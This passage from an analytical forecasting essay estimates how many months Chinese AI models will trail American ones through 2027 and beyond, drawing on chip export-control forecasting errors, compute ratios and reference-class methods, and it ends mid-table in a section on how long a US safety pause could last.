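estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past intuitive estimates and outcomes. If intuition has been worthless, ρ is 0 and the forecaster should use the class average. When Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk put its lag at a couple of weeks (0.5 months), while the average for Chinese models was seven months. If ρ were 0.3, the combined estimate would be 7 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 7), or about five months, and if ρ were 0.6, it would be about three. Nobody has measured ρ for such judgments, but even a generous value gives a much longer lag than his estimate.

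The psychologist Philip Tetlock has tested forecasters in large tournaments. One quality he looks for is calibration, which means that when a forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, about an hour's training, including practice with reference classes, improved people's scores by 6–12%. Without training or feedback, most people are badly calibrated. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time.

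Choosing the reference class is hard. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice to try several classes and think harder if they disagree. A forecast about Chinese models belongs to at least two: forecasts of Chinese technology under export controls, which include the chip record, and past measurements of how far Chinese models lag. Someone who expects China to catch up can compare K3 to Huawei's phone, and someone who doesn't can compare it to the 28 nm machine that the lithography company SMEE never sold. The essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls this "reference class tennis" and recommends reasoning about causes instead.

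Kokotajlo (2021), who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Taboo “Outside View”* that people often say they are using the outside view when they are only drawing an analogy, with few cases and weak similarities. He also objected to people who notice a bias and shift their estimate by whatever amount feels right. A forecaster who takes two months off China's lag "because everyone underestimates China" is doing this, since nothing in the chip record supports that number.

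### A test for carrying errors over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes requirements that Mary Hesse proposed for an analogy to support a conclusion. One is that the shared features caused the result in the known case. Another is that the new case is not known to differ in any feature essential to that cause.

Forecasts of Chinese chips and forecasts of Chinese AI models involve the same country, the same rival and the same export controls. The chip record carries over to models only if these similarities caused the errors in chip forecasts and can cause the same errors in model forecasts.

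| Cause of errors about chips | Usual error about China | At work for compute? | At work for models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a control as a fixed ceiling | Too low | Yes | Partly |
| Ignoring substitution and stockpiles | Too low | Yes, strongly | Partly, but past lags already reflect it |
| Underrating state support | Too low | Yes, in both directions | Little |
| Opacity | Either way | Yes, strongly | Little, once a model is public |
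| Mistaking a demonstration for volume | Too high | Yes | Only for the number of users served |
| Taking official targets at face value | Too high | Sometimes | Little, though companies' own benchmarks are similar |

### Why forecasts were too low

Analysts who expected SMIC to stall at 14 nm had assumed that an export control set a fixed limit on its progress. SemiAnalysis made a similar mistake about compute. It treated the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limit on Huawei's output in 2026, but Huawei designed a chip that didn't need HBM.

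A chip shortage delays AI models but doesn't limit how capable they can eventually become. People who expected the controls to keep Chinese models years behind came close to treating a delay as a permanent limit, and anyone who expects a control on models to work permanently could make the same mistake. K3's poor hacking results in July 2026 seemed to show that blocking answers about hacking had worked, but its successor did well in British tests by December.

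Compute forecasters also still have to account for substitution and stockpiles, such as Huawei's stored HBM and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate the country's AI servers while Nvidia retreats. A forecaster would overestimate the shortage by counting only Nvidia's lost sales, or the growth in total compute by counting only the Chinese companies' gains.

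Chinese model developers also find substitutes, through distillation and more efficient designs, but their average lag of seven months already reflects those methods. A forecaster who shortens that average because Chinese developers are resourceful counts their resourcefulness twice. The analysts who expected a ceiling at 14 nm left it out, because they started from the text of a rule instead of SMIC's record. Stockpiles also stay useful for longer in chipmaking, because a lithography machine bought in 2021 prints the same patterns today, while answers collected from an American model lose value as better models come out.

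Underrating state support may explain why some forecasts were too pessimistic about Chinese etching and deposition machines. It can't explain the record in lithography, which has had state money since 2002 and has still fallen behind its targets. Beijing also supports Huawei by keeping most of Nvidia's H200s out of mainland China, which gives Huawei more customers but leaves AI developers with fewer good chips. A forecaster who ignored this policy could underestimate Huawei's sales and overestimate the compute available for training.

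The state matters less for the best AI models than for chips, because the models come from companies competing for users and investors. Beijing's large AI program, "AI+", mostly promotes the use of AI. Rhodium Group reports that the program aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2029, and calls these targets vague. Meeting them would be little evidence of how capable the best Chinese model was.

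### Why forecasts were too high, or wrong in both directions

China's chip industry is so secretive that the AI Futures Project couldn't confirm when the lithography company Yuliangsheng was founded. Compute is nearly as hard to observe. In *China's memory giants have a record year*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company made HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who made it. If some of that memory is foreign, Epoch AI's split of Huawei chips into those with Chinese HBM and those with smuggled HBM is wrong, and so is any forecast of how fast Chinese HBM production will grow.

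AI models are much easier to check than chips, because outsiders can test them as soon as they come out. Developers hide how much compute they used and which data they trained on, which makes a lag hard to explain, but outsiders can still measure it. Unreleased models are the main thing outsiders can't see, and American companies have those too.

A lithography prototype may be ten years from use in a factory, and Huawei can launch an AI chip long before it has the memory to build many of them, so forecasters can easily mistake a prototype or a launch for volume production. Developers can reproduce a finished AI model by copying a file, and every copy works equally well. Chip volume still limits how many people can use the model at once. It therefore matters for predicting how much AI work China can do, but much less for predicting how good its best model will be.

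Official targets were the least accurate forecasts in the chip record. Flyvbjerg gives two reasons why plans are too hopeful. One is optimism bias, which is an honest mistake. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately overstate benefits and understate costs to win approval and money. Made in China 2025's goal of making 70% of the country's chips at home may reflect both. But discounting all Chinese targets would fail for compute, since Huawei made about twice as many AI chips in 2025 as its reported target.

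The closest equivalent for models is a company's choice of benchmarks. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose made DeepSeek V4 Pro look much closer to the frontier than US government tests did. With models, forecasters can correct for this simply by using outside tests.

### The same people forecast both

The best argument that the chip errors carry over to AI models is more about forecasters than technology. Many people who write about Chinese chips also write about Chinese models, and they often argue that China must stay behind because the US and its allies control a chokepoint, something China needs and can't make. Rhodium Group describes a belief in Washington that the US could "lock in" its lead through chips, cloud computing and frontier models, and calls that belief hubris. The expectation that SMIC would stall at 14 nm and the estimate that Chinese AI was three years behind both date from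 late 2022, and both underestimated China.

The motives that may have biased chip forecasts can also bias forecasts about AI models. The US official who underestimated Huawei's 2025 output by a factor of four was in charge of the export controls. CAISI, the AI testing center in that official's department, has published some of the longer estimates of China's lag. This is consistent with the idea that people who administer controls tend to think the controls are working. But CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is only one month longer than Epoch's average, so any bias in it is far smaller than the error about Huawei.

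The few forecasters who can be compared did not make matching errors about chips and AI models. If a mistaken belief about chips also spoiled forecasts of models, people who were wrong about one should be wrong about the other in the same direction. Dario Amodei correctly predicted that DeepSeek would fall further behind American companies in chips, but he was too pessimistic about Chinese reasoning models. Lennart Heim was also right that America would have a large advantage in compute, but he was too optimistic about Chinese models. SemiAnalysis's forecast of Huawei's output was almost exactly right for 2025 and far too low for 2026. Its claim that Chinese developers had too little compute to truly reach the frontier has arguably held up, since no Chinese model has led Epoch's index.

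Three forecasters are too few to rule out a connection. Someone who knows they misjudged SMIC because they trusted export controls too much should check whether their forecasts about AI models depend on the same belief. Other people have no reason to adjust their own forecasts for that person's mistake.

### Lithography machines and AI models develop differently

The case against carrying the errors over rests on how each technology improves.

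| | Advanced lithography machines | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes | Over 100,000 parts per EUV machine, 5,100 suppliers to ASML | A cluster of chips, data, and a few hundred people |
| Where the knowledge is | Largely in the heads of experienced engineers | Largely in published papers and downloadable models |
| How developers test it | Years of production in chip factories | Weeks or months on a cluster |
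| Pace of one developer | ASML: demonstration machine in 2006, full prototype in 2010, 5 nm production at TSMC in 2020 | Moonshot: new models in April, July and October 2026 |

Lithography depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down. In 2021 CSET asked seven industry experts what China most needed to make chip equipment. According to the AI Futures Project, they rated technical talent about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. The panel was small, but people in China's EUV program also said their prototype would have been nearly impossible without the "intimate knowledge" of former ASML employees.

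The testing also has to happen in order. Engineers run wafers, find a fault, decide whether the machine or some other step caused it, change something and run more wafers. A TSMC manager described ASML and TSMC as "one team" during this work. Extra money can buy more machines, but engineers still can't know which fault they will find next until they fix the current one.

Model developers can use methods that others have published, and they find out within months whether a new model works. A developer that releases a model every three months could release 56 in the 14 years between ASML's demonstration machine and 5 nm production. Forecasters can therefore check and correct forecasts about Chinese models much sooner than forecasts about Chinese chips.

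The difference between chips and AI models is one of degree. Training large models on Huawei's chips takes skills that few people have, and published methods don't replace a developer's own experiments. A fast-moving field also doesn't always favor the follower, because the leader can move fast too.

Chip forecasts usually concern a fixed level, such as making 7 nm chips on Chinese machines. ASML had a machine capable of this in 2015, and its current work doesn't change how hard that level is to reach. Model forecasts, however, usually concern the distance to a leader that keeps improving. TSMC advanced three process generations between 2018 and 2026, so a chipmaker that loses two years falls behind by less than one generation, but if the effective compute of American models grows 50-fold a year, a model developer that loses two years falls behind by a factor of 2,500 in effective compute.

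An error in years therefore means something different in each field. Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing unlike projects by predicting overruns as percentages instead of absolute amounts. Made in China 2025 allowed about ten years for immersion lithography machines, which took about eleven and a half, an overrun of 15%. Fifteen percent of a seven-month lag is about one month. Using percentages makes the numbers comparable, but the forecaster still needs a reason to think that the same cause will delay AI models.

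### Few cases, chosen afterward

The chip scorecard has nine settled entries, three of which are official targets. Of the other six, three were too low (one only partly), two were too high (one only recently), and one was about right. If errors in both directions were equally likely, there would be a 50% chance that at least three of the five wrong forecasts were too low, so chance could easily explain the excess of underestimates.

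Some of the cases are also linked. In 2025, US officials and Huawei's reported target both underestimated the company's AI chip output, so a reviewer who counts them separately counts one surprise twice. If *n* cases all have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, five cases are worth 1.7, and even a thousand would be worth just under two. Better evidence has to come from different companies, years and technologies.

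Flyvbjerg's studies of transport projects provide an example of a usable record. He and his colleagues reviewed several hundred forecasts and found that rail projects cost 44.7% more than planned on average. If the planners had only lacked good data, their errors should have averaged close to zero, so this average is strong evidence of bias. Some chip forecasts were too high and others too low, and there are too few errors to produce a meaningful average.

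Kahneman and Tversky found that people trust a little consistent evidence more than a lot of mixed evidence. Huawei's phone, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 are a small sample, and they look impressive together partly because the list leaves out the months in which nothing surprising happened.

The six causes also come from hindsight, and an analyst with enough causes can explain any result. The analyst can say that forecasters underrated state support if China does better than expected, or that they trusted official targets if it does worse. A cause is more convincing if it predicts an error before the outcome is known. If assuming a ceiling is a common mistake, Epoch's forecast of Huawei's output in 2028, which counts only chips with Chinese HBM, should prove too low.

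A common scale for surprises would also help. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) measured how far a quantity departed from its past trend and divided this by the width of the range the trend had predicted. US–China trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its trend, and the range was $71 billion wide, for a score of 1.5. K3's lag was about two months shorter than average, and past lags had varied over a range of ten months. If we use that range as a rough substitute for a predicted one, K3 scores only 0.2. SMIC's 7 nm chip in 2023 also fit the trend, if the trend was that China stayed two generations behind. Both events surprised people much more than their distance from the trend justified.

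### When forecasts change policy

Forecasts of Chinese technology can change what they predict. Suppose China has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone without new US controls and a 20% chance with them. If there is a 50% chance of new controls, China's overall chance is 40%. If this forecast alarms officials and raises the chance of new controls to 80%, China's chance falls to 28%. If China then fails, critics will say the forecaster overestimated China, even if the original numbers were right.

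Controls can also speed up the work they are meant to stop. After Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, it began supporting Chinese equipment makers, and the AI Futures Project links the founding of SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's parent company, to that change. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop China from buying the ASML immersion machines it can still import. A forecast that China won't be able to replace these machines for years makes the bill look more effective, which could help it pass. Chinese factories would then have to rely more on domestic machines, which need that use to improve, so the forecast could help speed up China's progress. Controls also encourage the use of obscure subsidiaries and middlemen, which makes later forecasts harder.

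Advances in AI models can also prompt policy changes. According to Rhodium Group, powerful new models have increased calls to restrict distillation, rented compute and supplies for China's chip industry, and Beijing could retaliate by restricting critical raw materials. But a shorter forecast leaves less time for policy to change. Washington changed its chip controls at least seven times between October 2022 and November 2026, or about once every eight months. At that pace, a ten-year lithography forecast would span about 15 changes, while a seven-month model forecast would span about one. New chip rules also take time to affect models because developers keep the chips they already have, though rules about access to American models can work faster.

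Kahneman and Tversky noticed that experts often assume normal conditions without saying so, which makes their ranges too narrow. For Chinese technology, policy changes are normal. A forecast that lists its assumptions about controls can be scored fairly even if the policy changes, but most of the chip forecasts didn't list theirs.

### What carries over to compute

All six causes affect forecasts of Chinese compute. The clearest pattern is that forecasters underestimate how much Huawei can make when one input is scarce. A forecast that multiplies the supply of that input by a fixed number of chips per unit should leave plenty of room for higher output, because Huawei may get around the shortage through smuggling, stockpiles or a different design.

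The chip record doesn't justify raising every estimate of Chinese compute. Some forecasts, such as those that expected large H200 deliveries in 2026, were too high. An unexpected Huawei chip may also be slow, or may replace an Nvidia chip the customer would otherwise have bought. So a correction that is right for the number of Huawei chips is too large for the computing power available to Chinese developers.

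### What carries over to models

The chip record doesn't justify a general adjustment to forecasts of how far Chinese AI models lag, in either direction. Even one of the worst errors in that record would have changed such a forecast very little. The US figure for Huawei's 2025 output was too low by about 600,000 chips, or roughly 410,000 H100 equivalents. Leaving these out would lower the estimate of Chinese compute at the end of 2025 from 2.8 million H100 equivalents to 2.4 million. That would lengthen the predicted lag by about two weeks if effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and by less than four weeks if it grows tenfold.

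Analysts ignored SMIC's record when they interpreted the export controls in 2022, and commentators repeated the mistake with AI models when they ignored the record of Chinese models in reacting to K3. The analysts were too pessimistic about SMIC and the commentators too optimistic about K3, so no fixed adjustment would have helped both groups, but starting from the past gap would have. Chinese models now have their own record of lags, measured repeatedly since 2023, which is a better reference class for the next model than the chip record.

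## How should a forecast of the US–China model gap be built?

A forecast of how far Chinese models will trail American ones should start from the past lag and adjust it only for specific changes whose effect the forecaster can estimate in months. For December 31, 2027, this approach gives a median lag of eight months, roughly an 80% chance of a lag between four and 14 months, and a 3% chance that a Chinese model leads. Most surprises about Chinese chips would move the median by a month or less.

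The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the question so that two strangers would agree on the answer.
2. Take the persistence forecast, seven months, and the spread of past lags, four to 14 months.
3. List what will probably differ from the years behind that average, and convert each difference into months.
4. Remove anything that past lags already reflect.
5. Halve what remains, because forecasters have a poor record of improving on persistence.
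6. Spread the probability around the result, with a separate figure for a Chinese lead.

### The starting point

A forecast of the lag on a fixed date needs a wider range than an estimate made on the day of a launch, because the lag can grow between launches. On July 25, 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3 on the ECI. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score 100 days earlier, so the lag was just over three months. None of the Chinese models that Epoch AI scored in the rest of the year did noticeably better, and by December 31 the lag had grown to eight and a half months.

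If Chinese developers release a better model every three months, the newest one is about six weeks old on an average day. Kimi K3's lag of about five months at launch therefore corresponds to an average lag of about six and a half months. That is close to the seven-month starting point, so recent launches give little reason to lower it.

### Adjusting for 2027

The lag formula converts a change in the compute deficit into months of lag. The result depends on g, the yearly growth of the US frontier's effective compute, which is probably near 50-fold but could be as low as tenfold.

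Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, compares the computing power installed in the US with everything Chinese companies can use. If Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licenses, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at 7. Rhodium expects something in between, so 9 is a reasonable guess. Going from 6 to 9 adds 1.2 months to the lag if g is 50 and 2.1 months if g is 10. Existing data centers have until mid-February to get licenses and new models take months to train, so some of that increase will come after 2027, and adding one month to the lag by the end of 2027 seems about right.

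That month already covers the loss of foreign chips, so a separate adjustment would count it twice. Some developers will lose a larger share of their compute than the country as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, relays a report by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centers outside China. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. But the forecast concerns the best Chinese model, whoever makes it, and if Moonshot runs short of compute, a better-supplied company could replace it as China's best. An estimate cited by Huxiu gives OpenAI and Anthropic each five times the compute of ByteDance's AI team and more than 36 times that of DeepSeek. With g at 50, a fivefold deficit implies a lag of five months and a 36-fold deficit implies 11.

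Parekh reports that, in internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 if American companies shut off distillation completely. That increase of 3–6 months is close to what the formula gives for losing a threefold gain from distillation. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Such defenses don't stop all distillation, and Chinese developers keep the data they already have. If a quarter of the full effect occurred by the end of 2027, the lag would grow by about a month.

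AI may also speed up American research more than Chinese research. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's researchers each used half a workday of AI agents' labor per day in May and 5.7 workdays in October. Experiments per researcher rose much less, to 1.7 times their 2025 level. Even if American software progress doubled while China's stayed the same, the lag after a year would rise only from 7.1 to 7.8 months, because a US frontier growing 100-fold a year would cover a given gap in fewer months. Chinese developers use agents too, so adding half a month to the forecast lag is enough.

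Longer release delays in the US would shorten the lag, at least if it is measured from public releases. When K3 came out, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because the legal situation was uncertain. If such delays grow by a month, the measured lag eventually shrinks by a month even though Chinese models are no better. With a lag of eight months, the best Chinese model at the end of 2027 will match an American model from about April 2027, so only delays to American releases around April affect the forecast for the end of the year. A delay in December 2027 has no effect on it. Subtracting half a month from the forecast lag allows for a modest increase in release delays.

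| Input | Months |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 7 |
| Compute, including foreign chips | +1 |
| Distillation | +1 |
| AI-assisted research in the US | +0.5 |
| US release delays | −0.5 |
| Total | 9 |
| After halving the adjustments | 8 |

Halving the adjustments means setting ρ to 0.5 in Kahneman and Tversky's formula. The exact value is a guess, but Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast is a reason for caution, because the compute deficit grew as he expected while the lag hardly changed.

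Other evidence falls on both sides of eight months. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by only four or five months in the British hacking tests, while scaling01 projected catch-up times of 8.6 to 11 months.

### From a number to a range

Past lags ran from four to 14 months, but that record covers only about three years, and the next lag could easily fall outside it. Treating the whole historical range as an 80% range leaves a fifth of the probability for lags that nobody has seen yet. A lognormal distribution does this well. It can't go below zero, and it makes a lag twice the median as likely as a lag half the median. With a median of eight months and a standard deviation of 0.45 in the logarithm, plus 3% for a Chinese lead, the forecast is:

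| Lag on December 31, 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A Chinese model leads | 3% |
| Under 4 months | 6% |
| 4–6 months | 19% |
| 6–8 months | 23% |
| 8–10 months | 19% |
| 10–14 months | 20% |
| Over 14 months | 10% |

The 3% starts from a rule of thumb by the mathematician Laplace for events that have never happened, which adds one success and one failure to the record. No Chinese model has led the ECI in the 16 quarters since the start of 2023, so the rule gives 1 ÷ 18, or about 6%. Because the gap in late 2026 is wide, the chance for 2027 should be lower.

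The most likely way for China to take the lead is for American companies to stop releasing stronger models. Even if they stopped in January, Chinese developers would need about 11 months to catch up at the pace scaling01 projected. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the US through smuggled chips, distillation and other channels. Chinese developers might also slow down after an American halt, because they would have nothing new to distill. Past lags are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the US deliberately slowed down, and anyone who expects that should forecast it separately.

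### How much should a chip surprise matter?

Suppose that domestic chips make up 40% of China's compute and that domestic supply turns out to be twice what forecasters expected. Total compute is then 40% higher than expected. In general, if domestic chips have a share s of the total and their supply is m times the expected amount,

reduction in lag, in years = ln(1 + s × (m − 1)) ÷ ln g

With g at 10, the lag shrinks by 0.146 years, or 1.8 months. With g at 50, it shrinks by one month.

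| Domestic share | Surprise in domestic supply | Total compute | Change in lag, g = 10 | Change in lag, g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Double | × 1.4 | −1.8 months | −1.0 months |
| 40% | Double, but half the extra chips only serve users | × 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| 40% | Half | × 0.8 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| 100% | Double | × 2 | −3.6 | −2.1 |
| 100% | Tenfold | × 10 | −12.0 | −7.1 |

These are full effects on the lag, and a forecaster who follows the procedure would halve them too. They also apply only once developers have installed the chips and trained models on them, so a factory that doubles its output in autumn 2027 will barely improve the best model that December. RAND observed that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than an individual training run, and the same is true of an unexpected increase in chip supply.

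Learning that China already had more chips than expected shouldn't shorten the forecast gap at all. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that is enough power for a million H100s, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents through 2025. Part of the paper's evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. This mismatch is weak evidence by itself, because China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are sent. The average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server is stronger evidence, since few ordinary servers cost that much.

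If the estimate is right, Chinese developers trained their past models on more compute than analysts thought. Since the models and their lags are the same as before, the developers must have used that compute less efficiently than it seemed. They would also have more to lose from strict enforcement.

Chip surprises matter much more if imports stop, because all of China's new chips would then be domestic and the last two rows of the table would apply. The think tank IFP estimated that if the US had banned all AI chip exports to China for 2026 and there had been no smuggling, the US would have gained 31 times as much computing power that year as China. If that ratio lasted until new chips made up most of both countries' supply, the deficit would rise from about 6 to 31. The lag would then grow by five months with g at 50, or nearly nine with g at 10.

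Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 show the same pattern. Under strict controls, the US has 17 times China's compute if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five times if it grows quickly. The lag is 3.8 months longer with slow growth than with fast growth if g is 50, and 6.4 months longer if g is 10. If the US lets Chinese companies rent American compute, the ratio is five with slow growth and three with fast growth, and the lag differs by only 1.6 to 2.7 months. A forecaster who expects strict controls should therefore follow Chinese chip production more closely than one who expects the US to allow rentals.

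After 2030, Chinese lithography machines could begin to remove the limit on production. Base rates from ASML's history imply that commercial 7 nm production on Chinese machines will start between 2032 and 2038. If it starts early and Chinese factories then expand without restriction, a tenfold surprise becomes possible, enough to eliminate today's compute deficit, but no surprise of comparable size can happen by the end of 2027.

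### Widening the range or moving the center

People who learn that past forecasts were wrong can move the center of the next forecast, or they can keep the center and widen the range. Moving the center helps only if past errors mostly went the same way and there are enough of them to estimate their average. If the true average error is b, individual errors vary around it with a standard deviation of s, and there are n independent cases, then correcting for the observed average improves future forecasts only if

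b² > s² ÷ n

Five chip errors with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent cases. The average error would then have to be more than three quarters as large as the typical variation. The chip errors went in both directions, so their average is probably much smaller than that.

Widening the range is also a less serious mistake. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. For a bell-shaped forecast, making the range twice as wide as it should be lowers the score by 0.32 points on average, while making it half as wide lowers it by 0.81. Moving the center one standard deviation in the wrong direction lowers it by 0.5.

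How much to widen the forecast range depends on the horizon. If the lag drifts randomly, its standard deviation grows with the square root of time, from 0.45 at one year to 0.78 at three years and 1.42 at ten.

| Horizon | Median lag if the US leads | 80% range if the US leads | Chance of a Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 months | 4.5–14 months | 3% |
| Three years | 8 months | 3–22 months | 10% |
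| Ten years | 8 months | 1–49 months | 25% |

The probabilities of a Chinese lead in three and ten years are judgments, as is the assumption that the lag drifts randomly. The lag has stayed within a range since 2023, so it may vary less than random drift would imply.

A one-year forecast can rely on the record of lags, and the chip errors don't justify shifting it or widening its range much. They do justify widening the range of a three-year forecast in both directions. Rhodium's ratios for 2030 run from 3 to 17, compared with 6 today. With g at 50, that difference alone could shorten the lag by two months or lengthen it by three. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about what comes later.

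At ten years the median means little, so the forecast should give probabilities for a range of outcomes. There is a 25% chance that China leads, about a 45% chance that it is less than a year behind, and a 30% chance that it is further behind. Chinese chipmaking matters most at this horizon, but past forecasts of Chinese lithography have been about right or too optimistic, so they still don't justify shifting the median in China's favor.

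Only forecasts of Huawei's output that rest on one scarce part need a lopsided range, with more room above the estimate than below it.

### Wording the question

"Will China catch up with the US in AI by the end of 2027?" is a bad question, because after K3's launch both sides could have claimed to be right. A better version is: "On December 31, 2027, how many days will have passed since a US company first released a model scoring at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best model then released by a company based in China?" It still needs a few rules:

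- **Source.** The scores are the central estimates on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page on January 31, 2028, which leaves a month for testing. If Epoch has stopped publishing them, the question is void.
- **Release.** A model counts from the day that any customer outside the company can use it. Internal use doesn't count, and neither does an announcement.
- **Version.** All scores, including those of old models, come from the same version of the index.
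- **Lead.** If a Chinese model has the highest score, the answer is "China leads".

The rule about versions matters because part of the apparent growth in the Artificial Analysis gap during 2026 came from a new version of the index, introduced on October 27, which includes tests on which Chinese models do badly. In one test of independent research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, according to Huxiu. A question that compared the gap in January with the gap in December would have mixed changes in the tests with changes in the models.

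A question about practical usefulness should also set a limit on spending per task. On the new version, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. A question about one skill needs a test of that skill, such as the hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI. A question about open-weight models would no longer be about China if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

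Questions about chips have to distinguish between building a working machine and producing chips in volume. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's DUV question set a speed threshold that excluded slow prototypes, but a fast machine could have met the threshold before any factory had sold a chip made with it. Someone interested in supply could ask whether Chinese factories will process 100,000 wafers with Chinese immersion machines in 2030. The factories probably won't publish their wafer counts, so the question has to name an outside analyst whose estimate will settle it.

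### What should change the forecast?

Few events in 2027 should move the forecast for the end of that year by much.

| Event | Change to the median lag |
|---|---|
| Several Chinese flagships in a row have unusually short or long lags on the ECI | Halfway toward their average |
| The US refuses most licenses for data centers that serve Chinese companies | Up by about half a month |
| The US approves most of them | Down by about half a month |
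| American companies cut off nearly all distillation | Up by one to two months |
| American companies delay their spring releases by longer than usual | Down by up to the extra delay |

A forecast three years ahead also depends on how much high-bandwidth memory China makes and on whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or another leading developer pre-trains its best model on Chinese chips without falling further behind.

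Most of the news that attracts attention should not change the forecast. Neither an EUV prototype nor an official target can affect models in 2027. An earlier launch date for a Huawei chip means little if there isn't enough memory to build it. Nobody can convert the figure in a headline like *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* into a gap in months.

A strong new model should change the forecast only slightly, if at all. Axios wrote that K3 had reset the AI race overnight, at a time when American officials and AI leaders were taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Someone who had expected an average lag of seven months and saw a lag of five months at launch should have added six weeks to the launch figure to make the two comparable. The difference between them is then about two weeks.

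## What changes for forecasts of AI risk?

An error in forecasting Chinese AI hardly changes forecasts of when a dangerous capability will first exist, because American companies build the most advanced models. It matters more for forecasts of how soon a Chinese developer will have that capability and how soon anyone can download a model that has it. It also affects estimates of how long American companies could slow down for safety before a Chinese company overtook them.

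### Three dates

The date when AI will be able to break into well-defended computer networks depends on whether the forecast covers any model, only Chinese models, or only models that anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in British hacking tests, shows how far apart these three dates can be.

| Date | Example | What decides it | If China's supply of domestic chips doubles |
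|---|---|---|---|
| First model anywhere | June 2026 (Mythos 5) | American compute and research | Almost no change |
| First Chinese model | October 24, 2026 (K3.1 Pro) | The first date plus the lag | About a month earlier |
| First downloadable model | November 2026 (K3.1 Pro's weights) | A developer's decision to publish | About a month earlier, if the developer still publishes |

A small error about Chinese progress moves the expected first date by the size of the error multiplied by the chance that China gets there first. With a 3% chance of a Chinese lead at the end of 2027, a two-month error moves it by about two days. In ten years, with a 25% chance of a Chinese lead, a one-year error would move it by three months. China could also bring the first date forward indirectly, if fear of a close rival led American companies to cut back on testing. That effect depends on what Americans believe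 about China, so a bad forecast could cause it even if Chinese AI hadn't changed.

The American frontier is usually the larger source of error in forecasting the second date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Until November, the most bullish of these forecasters gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027. A revision of about a year moves the expected Chinese date by about a year, far more than any plausible surprise about Huawei would.

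The third date depends on company policy as well as capability. The best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only four months on average in 2026, largely because Chinese companies publish their weights. But Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If that continues, the third date could come well after the second, and forecasts of Chinese chips would be little help in predicting it. An American company could also publish a dangerous model first.

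Publishing a model matters for safety because nobody can recall it once it is downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards, which are often weak to begin with. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. But running a model as large as Kimi K3 requires a cluster of expensive chips, so for a lone attacker, the relevant date is when a much smaller model has the same skill.

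### How long could the leader slow down?

Many people who worry about losing control of AI want developers to slow down while researchers work on safety. China's lag limits how long the United States could slow down alone. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models. Chinese companies would have less to distill or steal during a pause. For both estimates to be right, Chinese progress would have to fall to between a third and two thirds of the usual American pace.

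The gap between the companies' best internal models matters more here than the gap between released ones. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and outsiders don't know how long Chinese companies hold their models back. Suppose American companies have their models for six weeks before release, and Chinese companies have theirs for up to three months. The true lag could then be up to about six weeks longer or shorter than the measured one. A cautious leader would plan for the shorter lag and start again while it still had a lead of, say, two months.

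| Measured lag | Longest pause if Chinese progress continues | If Chinese progress halves | If it continues, allowing for unreleased models | Cautious pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
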